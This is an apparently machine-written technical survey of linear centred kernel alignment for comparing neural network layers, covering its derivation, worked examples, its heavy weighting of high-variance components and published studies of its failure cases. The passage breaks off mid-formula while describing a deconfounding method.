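# Linear centred kernel alignment across networks of different depth, and how the choice of kernel changes its results

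## What centred kernel alignment computes

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity between two neural networks, or between two layers of the same network. It compares how each arranges the same set of inputs and gives a number from 0 to 1. Researchers use it on networks that differ in size, in training data or only in their random starting weights. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, counts CKA among the most commonly used.

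Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Suppose that two image classifiers, one with 12 layers and one with 48, process the same 1,000 photographs, and we want to know which layers of the deep network correspond to layer 6 of the shallow one, and how alike they are. Matching neurons one by one does not work, because the two layers may have different numbers of neurons and, since training starts from random weights, neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other. Comparing the final outputs does not help much either, because, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out, two networks can behave alike while their inner layers differ.

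### From activations to Gram matrices

Centred kernel alignment compares two layers using their activations, the numbers that their neurons produce. Each layer's activations form a table, called its representation or activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The two tables, X and Y, must have the same n inputs in the same order, but they may have different numbers of columns, such as 64 in X and 2,048 in Y. In a convolutional network, each image produces a grid of activations, which can be flattened into a single row.

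A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs from their activations. The linear kernel is the dot product of the two rows, x · x′. The Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel, depends on the distance between the rows:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 when two rows coincide and decays towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets the distance scale of that decay. With a small σ, only close neighbours score noticeably above 0, so the kernel emphasises local structure, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA to neural networks, set σ to a fraction c of the median distance between inputs within the representation. This fraction is called the relative bandwidth.

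Applying the kernel to every pair of the n inputs gives the Gram matrix. K is the Gram matrix of X, and L is the Gram matrix of Y. With the linear kernel, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Both matrices are n × n regardless of how many neurons the layers have, so a 64-neuron layer can be compared directly with a 2,048-neuron layer.

Centring then subtracts the row mean and column mean from each entry of the Gram matrix K and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. The result is HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. With the linear kernel, this is equivalent to subtracting each neuron's average activation before taking dot products.

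*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) shows how much centring can change the alignment score. In its example, half the points sit at (−1, 0) with label −1 and half at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. The points separate perfectly by label, so the kernel and the labels should agree completely. The added constant lowers the uncentred score to 0.707, and centring raises it to 1. The paper also reports how well the score correlated with the accuracy of real kernels on five datasets. The correlation was 0.94 or above on all five with centring. The uncentred score did nearly as well on most of them, but its correlation fell to −0.45 on the Splice dataset.

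### HSIC, CKA and an example by hand

The overlap of two centred Gram matrices is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it has a simpler reading: multiply the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and add up all the products. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed the quantity as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. As a similarity score it has one defect. Multiply every activation in X by 10 and the linear HSIC rises a hundredfold, although the arrangement of the inputs is the same. CKA removes this by dividing by the sizes of the two centred matrices:

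CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a vector of n² numbers. Unlike the cosine between two arbitrary vectors, it is never negative, because each centred Gram matrix is itself a table of dot products, and the inner product of two such tables is at least zero.

Linear CKA can be computed by hand when each layer has one neuron. Suppose four inputs have activations (−3, −1, 1, 3) in one layer and (−1, −1, 1, 1) in the other. Both lists average zero, so they need no centring. Each linear Gram matrix holds the sixteen pairwise products of its list, so the entry for inputs 1 and 4 is −9 in the first matrix and −1 in the second. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and summing the products gives 64. The square root of the sum of squared entries is 20 for the first matrix and 4 for the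 second. Linear CKA is 64 divided by the product of these two values, or 64/80 = 0.8.

Squaring the ordinary correlation between the two lists gives the same number. Their dot product is 8 and their squared lengths are 20 and 4, so their correlation is 8/√80, or about 0.894, and its square is 0.8. When each layer has a single neuron, linear CKA always equals the squared correlation. A Gaussian kernel gives a different result for the same eight numbers. With σ set to the median distance in each layer (3 and 2), CKA is about 0.86.

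For wider layers the link to correlation survives in a more general form. If X and Y have centred columns, then

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. The identity follows from the fact that a trace does not change when one moves the last factor of a product to the front, which turns the left side into tr(YᵀXXᵀY). Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one neuron in Y with one neuron in X, taken over all inputs; divided by n − 1, it is their covariance. Comparing two tables of similarities between inputs is thus the same as taking every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, squaring the covariances and summing them. Linear CKA becomes

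‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

This form also takes much less compute and memory when inputs outnumber neurons. For 50,000 inputs, a Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, whereas YᵀX for two layers of 512 neurons has 262,144.

The covariance form also shows a limit of the linear kernel. If one layer's activations are again (−3, −1, 1, 3) and the other layer computes their squares, (9, 1, 1, 9), the first list determines the second, but their covariance is zero, and so is linear CKA. A zero from the linear kernel therefore rules out only a linear relation. With a universal kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC computed on the whole population rather than a sample is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent.

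### What changes the score and what does not

Linear and RBF CKA both stay the same when the same vector is added to the activations for every input. They also stay the same when the activations are rotated or reflected, including when the neurons are reordered, because these changes preserve dot products and distances. Scaling all activations by the same factor leaves linear CKA unchanged, but it leaves RBF CKA unchanged only if σ is scaled by that factor too, which the median rule ensures.

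Neither form is invariant to general invertible linear maps, such as scaling one neuron and not the others. Suppose X has two neurons with activations (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), and Y has one neuron identical to the first of these. Linear CKA is 0.71. Multiplying the shared neuron in X by 10 raises the score above 0.999, while multiplying the other neuron by 10 instead lowers it to 0.01. Both changes preserve the information in X, because dividing by 10 reverses them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the best-correlated linear combinations of the two sets of neurons, gives 1 in all three cases.

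Maithra Raghu and colleagues made a reasonable argument in 2017 for preferring CCA, which is unaffected by invertible linear maps. If a fully connected layer follows such a map, its weights can undo it, and the network computes exactly what it did before. By this argument, a similarity measure should ignore the map.

Kornblith and colleagues gave two answers. One is a theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Let X and Y be two such layers with p neurons each, and suppose that in each of them the n rows are linearly independent. Add p − n further rows to X so that it becomes an invertible square matrix X′, and extend Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. So an invertible linear map always leads from one layer to the other, and a measure that ignores such maps must give X and Y the same score against any third representation.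 A trained layer and a table of random numbers would come out equal. (Centring only lowers the threshold from n neurons to n − 1.)

The condition is easy to meet. A convolutional layer with 96 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 98,304 activations per image, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the standard set of small photographs in this literature. A measure that is unchanged by rotations, reflections and the rescaling of single neurons is also unchanged by every invertible linear map, because each such map consists of a rotation or reflection, then a stretching of the axes, then another rotation or reflection.

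When there are far more inputs than neurons, the theorem does not apply, and the case rests on Kornblith and colleagues' other answer, that the scale of a direction is meaningful. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes training, whereas rotating them generally does not. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, the directions that explain most of the variance. In Transformer encoders trained for translation, they found that feature scale differed between attention and feed-forward sublayers consistently across networks, a difference CCA cannot detect.

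This is good evidence that scale carries information about how networks learn. It does not show that a direction matters in proportion to its variance, because a later layer can still amplify a low-variance direction, as Raghu's argument implies. Even rotations are not always harmless. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation would destroy that meaning. Kornblith and colleagues themselves called measuring similarity between representations "an ill-defined problem".

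### Reading a heatmap

A CKA heatmap for the networks of 12 and 48 layers is a grid of 12 rows and 48 columns that shows the CKA score for every pair of layers, with brighter cells for higher scores. The brightest cell in row 6 marks the layer of the deep network that best matches layer 6 of the shallow one. If the two networks pass through similar stages at similar relative depths, the brightest cells form a diagonal ridge that advances about four columns per row. If a row has a long stretch of almost equally bright cells, many layers of the deep network match that row's layer about equally well, so the exact position of the maximum is not very informative.

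A heatmap comparing a network's layers with one another is square and symmetric, with 1s along the diagonal. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) includes many such heatmaps for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The heatmaps for smaller networks show a checkerboard, because activations taken just after an addition resemble each other more than those inside the blocks. Those for larger networks also show a large bright square, which is a long run of layers with nearly identical scores. The axes extend well past the network's stated depth because that depth counts only convolutional layers, while the plots include every intermediate step.

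Some studies reduce the grid to one number. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes two ways to do this, averaging over all pairs of layers or averaging over each layer's best match. Two identical networks score 1 with the best-match average but normally score less with the average over all pairs, because it includes pairs of layers that do not correspond.

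### Origins of the measure and of the linear default

Linear CKA has the same formula as the RV coefficient, which the statistician Yves Escoufier introduced in the early 1970s. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, presented it as a measure of similarity between two configurations of the same n individuals. Food scientists use it to test whether wines that taste alike also have similar chemistry. An older relative, the congruence coefficient, is the cosine between two tables of factor scores. According to Abdi (2022), in *Congruence*, it goes back to Cyril Burt, and Ledyard Tucker named it.

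Machine learning researchers arrived at the formula while working on a different problem. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues wanted a way to choose a kernel for a classification task before any training. They took the cosine between the kernel's Gram matrix and an ideal one, whose entries are +1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 otherwise. Cortes and colleagues later added centring. Josse and Holmes, in *Tests of independence and Beyond* (2013), observe that kernel researchers seem to have overlooked the RV coefficient, although statisticians had already studied its behaviour in small samples. Neuroscientists had meanwhile developed representational similarity analysis, which also compares tables of similarities between stimuli. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes it as closely related to linear CKA.

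Kornblith and colleagues (2019) found similar results with the linear and Gaussian kernels "across most experiments" and reported the linear one unless they stated otherwise. The linear kernel has no bandwidth to choose, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, which Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) still cite as an advantage in *SOTAlign*. Nguyen and colleagues adopted linear CKA because it had reliably matched corresponding layers of networks with the same architecture, and they saved memory by computing it from unbiased HSIC estimates on small batches. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) lists four common variants, linear and RBF, each with or without bias correction, and uses the plain linear one by default.

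The default is therefore based on convenience and on a comparison made mainly with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, plus some Transformer encoders. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether kernels other than these two would suit neural networks better, and whether linear CKA weights each direction of variation correctly.

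## How a few high-variance directions decide the linear score

Linear CKA gives much more weight to directions in which the activations vary more, so a single principal component can account for almost all of a layer's score even when the layer has hundreds of them.

### The weight of each component

The weights become visible when each centred Gram matrix is split into its principal components:

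XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ

Here uᵢ lists the positions of the n inputs along component i of X, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. λᵢ is the variance of that component times n − 1, a factor that cancels. vⱼ and μⱼ describe Y in the same way.

Each pair of components adds λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² to the overlap of the two matrices. Within one representation, different components are uncorrelated, so the overlap of XXᵀ with itself is simply Σλᵢ². Linear CKA is therefore

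Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ² )

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions on component i of X and on component j of Y. Linear CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the product of the two components' variances, then adds up the results over all pairs. Kornblith and colleagues, who wrote the score in this form, point out that CCA contains the same squared correlations without the variances. Its mean squared correlation is Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p, where p is the number of components in the smaller representation.

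If λ₁ and μ₁ are far larger than all the other variances, the denominator is close to λ₁μ₁, and every other term in the numerator is negligible compared with λ₁μ₁. The score is then approximately (u₁ · v₁)², the squared cosine between the two first components, and the other components have almost no effect on it. A few inputs with very large activations can produce such a dominant component, and so can a subset of inputs that lies far from the rest.

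### An example with eleven components

Suppose each representation has one component of variance 90 and ten of variance 1. If the two representations share only the large component and the others are uncorrelated, the numerator of linear CKA is 90 × 90 = 8,100 and the denominator is 8,100 + 10 = 8,110, so the score is about 0.999. If they share only the ten small components, the numerator is 10 and the score is about 0.001. CCA reverses the order, giving 1/11 in the first case and 10/11 in the second.

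An older method, orthogonal Procrustes, falls between the two. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Kornblith and colleagues note that the quality of the best fit depends on the sum of the singular values of YᵀX, whereas linear CKA uses the sum of their squares. In the example, each shared component therefore contributes its variance rather than its variance squared.

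| Measure (1 = identical) | Only the large component shared | Only the ten small components shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Procrustes, as a normalised similarity | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The large component holds 90% of the variance but accounts for 99.9% of the linear CKA denominator, because squaring widens the gap between large and small variances. Even with a variance of about 3.2, or 24% of the total, it would contribute as much to the denominator as the ten small components together.

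The participation ratio measures how concentrated the variance is:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) equals the number of components when all have the same variance, and it approaches 1 when one component holds nearly all the variance. In the example it is 100²/8,110, or about 1.233, although there are eleven components. When two representations have the same set of variances, a shared component that holds a fraction f of the variance adds f² × PR to linear CKA. The large component holds 0.9 of the variance, so it adds 0.81 × 1.233, which is 0.999 again. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, recall a long-standing observation that the effective dimensionality of a network's layers is far below their number of neurons. Real layers are therefore closer to this example than to one with eleven equal components.

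### The case for weighting by variance

The choice between 0.999 and 0.09 depends on whether the large components should be weighted so heavily. Kornblith and colleagues argue that they should, because distances between inputs depend mainly on these components and have proved useful. Style transfer, for example, redraws one picture in the manner of another by comparing images through a network's activations.

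They also looked at how much of a layer two networks share when only their starting weights differ. They took the principal components of a layer in one network and applied the other network's Gram matrix to each. The two Gram matrices had nearly the same effect on the largest components, but not on the rest. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. An unweighted average over that layer would mostly reflect the fifty or so components that change with the random seed.

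This supports giving large components more weight, but not specifically weighting them by the product of the variances. Kornblith and colleagues describe a family of other weightings, based on a regularised form of CCA called canonical ridge. It replaces each variance λ by λ/(λ + κ), where κ is a constant that the user chooses. With κ = 0 all components count equally, as in CCA, and as κ grows the score approaches linear CKA, which has no constant to choose. In the example with eleven components, sharing only the large one gives a score of 0.09 at κ = 0, 0.28 at κ = 1, 0.91 at κ = 10 and 0.999 in the limit. Kornblith and colleagues preferred not to use the family for exploratory work, because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on sample size.

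### Deleting the small components of BERT

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether small principal components carry only noise and can therefore be ignored. They used BERT, a Transformer language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original layer. At each stage they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the layer's activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews.

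Each measure's threshold was the average distance it gave between networks pretrained from different random seeds. A deletion counted as detectable once it moved the layer further than that. In the last layer, linear CKA reached its threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes reached its threshold at about 85% of components, with accuracy at 70%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity, reached its threshold at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

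The variance-weighted formula explains why linear CKA reacts late as components are deleted. Linear CKA between a layer and its k largest components is the square root of those components' share of Σλᵢ². In the example with eleven components, deleting all ten small ones lowers linear CKA only to 0.9994, while the Procrustes similarity falls to 0.95.

PWCCA did badly when Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT network with every layer of another that differed only in its random seed. By PWCCA, the two versions of layer 7 were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. By linear CKA, they were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. By Procrustes, this was true only for layers four or five steps away. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialisation adds noise mainly to unimportant components, and that CCA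 may give these too much weight.

They then turned both checks into a benchmark. In each set of representations, they used the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. They recorded every other representation's distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A measure scores well if larger distances go with larger accuracy gaps.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
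|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and seed | Probe: question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT layer and seed | Probe: film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and seed | Probe: film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
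| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14 layer and seed | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet-14 layer and seed | Probe: house numbers (SVHN) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet-14 seed | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

(PWCCA has no values for the image networks because their layers have more neurons than there were inputs.)

Linear CKA narrowly came first in all four comparisons that varied the layer, but fell well behind when the differences lay in small components. HANS is a test on which 100 copies of the same model scored from 0 to nearly 60%, depending on the fine-tuning seed. Linear CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.66 at layer 7, slightly better than the other measures, but 0.19 at layer 12, where Procrustes reached 0.47 and PWCCA 0.57. No measure did well on antonyms, numerical reasoning or corrupted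 images.

The study is a weaker argument against using linear CKA to match layers across networks of different depth than its 97% figure suggests. Successive layers also differ in their large components, and linear CKA did as well as any other measure at matching them. The risk is greater when someone compares the same layer in two versions of a model and takes a score near 1 as proof that they behave alike. Deletion is also artificial, since training does not normally remove 700 components and leave the rest untouched. But the probe's drop in accuracy shows that low-variance components held usable information, as expected from Raghu's argument for CCA.

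In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) gradually adjusted an artificial dataset to raise its similarity to neural recordings, and noted the score at which it captured each principal component of the recordings. The dataset captured the largest component first. It captured small components at much higher scores under CKA than under an angular form of Procrustes, so a dataset can reach a high CKA score while still lacking them. Angular CKA, which is the arccosine of the CKA score, was more sensitive to the small components than plain CKA. The conversion spreads out values near 1, but it doesn't change which of two pairs is rated more similar.

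### Similar scores for trained and untrained networks

Ding and colleagues deliberately removed information from BERT. Davari and colleagues found high CKA scores between networks that had learned quite different things. They trained one nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising the images. They left a third network at its random starting weights. Across five seeds, the early layers of the correctly trained network had relatively high CKA with the early layers of both others.

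The convolution filters in the first two layers, the small patterns that the network detects in an image, were plainly different in the three networks. This is weak evidence that the representations differed, because different filters can still produce rotated copies of one representation, which CKA is meant to treat as equal. Davari and colleagues got stronger evidence by training linear classifiers, or probes, on the first two layers of each network. They found that the features were not equally useful for recognising the images, and a rotation cannot explain this gap because a linear classifier can undo a rotation.

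A likely reason is that all three networks receive the same photographs. Strong differences between images, such as in overall brightness, pass through almost any set of filters, trained or not, and may supply the largest components of an early layer. The features that training adds could then be in smaller components, which have little effect on the score. Davari and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the size of the effect seems to depend on the network. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, but these were much less similar to those of untrained networks. Interpreting a high score between early layers therefore requires a comparison with an untrained network. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA itself.

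### Low scores for layers that hold the same information

The same weights can also push the score towards 0. Suppose X has ten components, each with variance 1, and Y has the same ten plus 1,000 components of unrelated noise, each also with variance 1. The numerator is 10 and the denominator is √10 × √1,010, so linear CKA is only 0.10, although Y contains everything in X.

The score depends on how the noise is spread across components as well as on its total variance. If each of the 1,000 noise components has a variance of 0.1, the total variance is 100 and the score is 0.71. With the same total variance in a single component, the score drops to 0.03.

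Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when training networks to find new solutions to a task. Their method penalises a network during training for being similar to an earlier one. With linear CKA as the penalty, the new network could keep the old solution in a few dimensions and fill the others with irrelevant activity. They calculated that when this activity is strong noise with many more dimensions than there are inputs, linear CKA falls to √(PR/P), where PR is the participation ratio of the old solution and P is the number of inputs. If the old solution occupies k dimensions, this value is at most √(k/P). For 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, the upper bound is about 0.03.

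A linear regression from the noisy network to the old one remains perfect. Regression in the opposite direction fails, with an R² of about k/P, because the old network cannot predict the noise. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used regression from the new network to the old as their penalty, and they note that CCA would also have closed the loophole. The score of 0.03 is misleading as a test of whether the old solution is still there, but reasonable as a measure of whether the two layers have most of their variance in the same directions.

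Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, even without noise, linear CKA can tend to 0 between two networks that compute the same function and whose layers are related by an exact linear map. Duplicating neurons is enough to cause this. Replacing a neuron with 100 copies, each with its outgoing weights divided by 100, leaves the next layer's input unchanged but gives the neuron's feature 100 times the variance. For example, suppose two networks start with the same two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. If one network has 100 copies of the first feature and the other has 100 copies of the second, the variances are 100 and 1 in one network and 1 and 100 in the other. Linear CKA is then 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

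A low score is thus weak evidence that two layers hold different information. High scores are more informative. Yamins and Nayebi show that high linear CKA implies high similarity by Procrustes and by regularised linear regression. But how high the score must be for this to hold depends on the low-variance components. If two layers share one component of variance 100 and each also has 10,000 unrelated components of variance 0.1, linear CKA is 0.99 while the Procrustes similarity is 0.09, because the shared component holds about a tenth of the total variance.

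## How the choice and grouping of inputs decide the score

A linear CKA score compares two layers on one set of inputs. The principal components and variances of the layers' activations on those inputs determine the score, so the same two layers can score differently on another set of inputs.

Changing the inputs can change the linear CKA between two layers from 1 to 0. Suppose each layer has one neuron. The first outputs +1 for circles and −1 for squares, while the second outputs +1 for red shapes and −1 for blue ones. On a set of red circles and blue squares, the neurons always agree and linear CKA is 1. Adding blue circles and red squares until all four combinations are equally common reduces the neurons' correlation, and therefore linear CKA, to 0. Klabunde and colleagues list this as a known confound, since features can occur together in the data even when the models use them to different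 extents.

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the choice of dataset matters for real networks. They computed linear CKA between every two of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so one dataset's scores explain on average a little over half of the variation in another's. Scores varied most for pairs of models with moderate similarity. The similarity patterns for aircraft photographs and medical images matched those for few other datasets. Relative similarities were most consistent among models trained without labels and least consistent among models trained to classify labelled images. Differences in model size also lowered the consistency,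 but less than the training objective did.

### Moving one group of inputs

Davari and colleagues worked out what happens to linear CKA when some inputs move and the rest stay put. Take a centred representation X and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a share s of the inputs in place and move all the others by the same distance t in the same direction. As t grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

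s/(1 − s) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √PR

Here m is the average activation vector of the unmoved group in X, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all activation vectors, and PR is the participation ratio of X. The factors before √PR give the between-group share of variance, the fraction of X's variance that comes from the difference between the two groups' averages.

The limit follows from the formula for linear CKA in terms of components. When t is large, almost all the variance in the copy lies along the direction of the move, and an input's position along it depends only on its group. The copy's centred Gram matrix therefore approaches a multiple of uuᵀ, where u takes one value for the unmoved inputs and another for the moved ones, with mean 0 and length 1. Linear CKA becomes

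uᵀXXᵀu / √Σλᵢ²

The numerator is the between-group share times Σλᵢ, and the denominator is Σλᵢ/√PR, so their ratio is the between-group share times √PR. This ratio depends on how the inputs are divided into groups, not on the direction of the move.

Suppose a tenth of the inputs stay in place (s = 0.1), the squared length of their average is 0.2 times the average squared length, and the participation ratio is 16. The between-group share is then 0.1/0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.022, and multiplying it by √16 gives a limiting score of about 0.09. Because CKA ignores a shift that all inputs share, moving nine tenths of the inputs has the same effect as moving the remaining tenth the opposite way. Moving only 10% of the inputs can therefore lower the score from 1 to about 0.09.

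The distance does not have to be enormous. If the group moves in a direction that X does not use at all, the same example gives these scores, with distance in multiples of the root-mean-square length of the activation vectors:

| Distance moved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The limit of the score is close to 1 if the two groups are already so far apart in X that the gap between them accounts for nearly all of its variance, because the between-group share and the participation ratio are then both close to 1. The drop in the score is large when the move widens a gap that accounted for little of the variance in X.

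The normalised Procrustes similarity also changes. In the worked case it approaches the square root of the between-group share, about 0.15. CCA stays at 1 if the move is in a new direction and the inputs sufficiently outnumber the neurons, because the copy still contains every original component.

### One outlier, or one class

The theorem also applies when only one input moves. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 16, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to 4/9,999, or about 0.0004, as one input of average length moves farther away, although the other 9,999 have not moved relative to one another. The input must move about 66 times the typical length just to halve the score. Davari and colleagues connect this corollary with other researchers' finding that a few inputs have very large activations in large networks.

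Suppose a flat boundary separates the two groups, so that w · x is above some threshold for one group and below it for the other. If the direction of the move v is perpendicular to w, then w · (x + tv) = w · x. Every input keeps its exact distance from the boundary, and the same linear classifier works equally well on both versions, but linear CKA still falls to the limit. The move also has no effect on the next layer's output if all of that layer's weight vectors are perpendicular to v. Such directions usually exist near the end of a classifier. For example, when 64 neurons feed ten outputs, at least 54 independent directions have no effect on the outputs.

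Davari and colleagues tested both corollaries on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks wide-margin boundaries. It separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations of one whole class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. Linear CKA between the original and moved activations, averaged over the ten classes, quickly fell to about 0, while a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations also lowered the score, but over much larger distances. In a related test on two artificial clouds of points, RBF CKA also fell unless its bandwidth was small.

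A score near 0 is not clearly wrong in these tests, because the distances between the moved class and the other nine did change, and a measure of how a layer arranges its inputs should register that. The tests are evidence against using a low CKA score to argue that two layers support different classifications.

### Heatmaps made to order

The translations in those tests were artificial edits to stored activations. Davari and colleagues then changed the networks themselves. They chose a target heatmap and further trained a trained network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the CKA between every pair of layers close to the target. An automatic rule balanced these goals by giving the heatmap less weight when accuracy on validation images dropped by more than a set amount, and more weight otherwise.

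The original network classified 85.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table gives the accuracy after 30 more passes through the training data, for linear CKA and for RBF CKA at three relative bandwidths c.

| Target heatmap | Linear | RBF, c = 0.2 | RBF, c = 0.4 | RBF, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
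| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 85.3% | 81.7% | 84.3% |

With the linear kernel, retraining the network to produce any of the three heatmaps lowered its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The Gaussian kernel gave little protection against this manipulation. Only the attempt to make all layers dissimilar at the two larger bandwidths lowered accuracy noticeably, by 4.2 and 1.6 points. On corrupted images, the three networks retrained with linear CKA averaged between 65.5% and 66.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the original.

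Davari and colleagues then used pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow and a sword as targets for linear CKA heatmaps. The resulting heatmaps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a more practical experiment, they retrained ResNet-34 networks two, four and five times the usual width, whose heatmaps contained patterns absent from the normal-width network's. Retraining removed the patterns and left heatmaps almost identical to those of the normal-width network. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The new heatmaps persisted even when the inputs were scans of lymph nodes, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 photographs used for retraining.

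In the last hidden layer of one network retrained to make all layers similar, part of a single class had moved far away from all other inputs. The network was not explicitly trained to make this shift, but the shift explains how retraining produced its heatmap. A displaced group can raise or lower scores. Linear CKA between two layers approaches 1 if the same inputs lie far out in both, because the layers then have the same dominant component, and it drops if the group lies far out in only one.

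These experiments show that networks with almost the same accuracy can have nearly any heatmap, so a network's behaviour cannot be read directly from its heatmap. The experiments are weaker evidence about networks that were not trained to match a target heatmap. Davari and colleagues write that some of the problematic transformations "are not necessarily encountered in many applications". They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloaded pretrained models.

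Some researchers use CKA as a training goal. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) included such an experiment on neural representations from different subjects. Training increased CKA within the training batches. On held-out data, however, agreement between subjects, measured by representational similarity analysis, fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the weight on the similarity goal rose from 0 to 30.

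### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Inputs can also affect the score when no group of them is an outlier, because the Gram matrix of an early layer, trained or not, depends partly on how similar the photographs themselves are to one another.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to remove this inherited part. They compute a Gram matrix K⁰ from the raw inputs, such as pixel values, with the same kernel as for the layers. For each layer's Gram matrix K they then find the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best and subtract it:

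α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩ and dK = K − αK⁰

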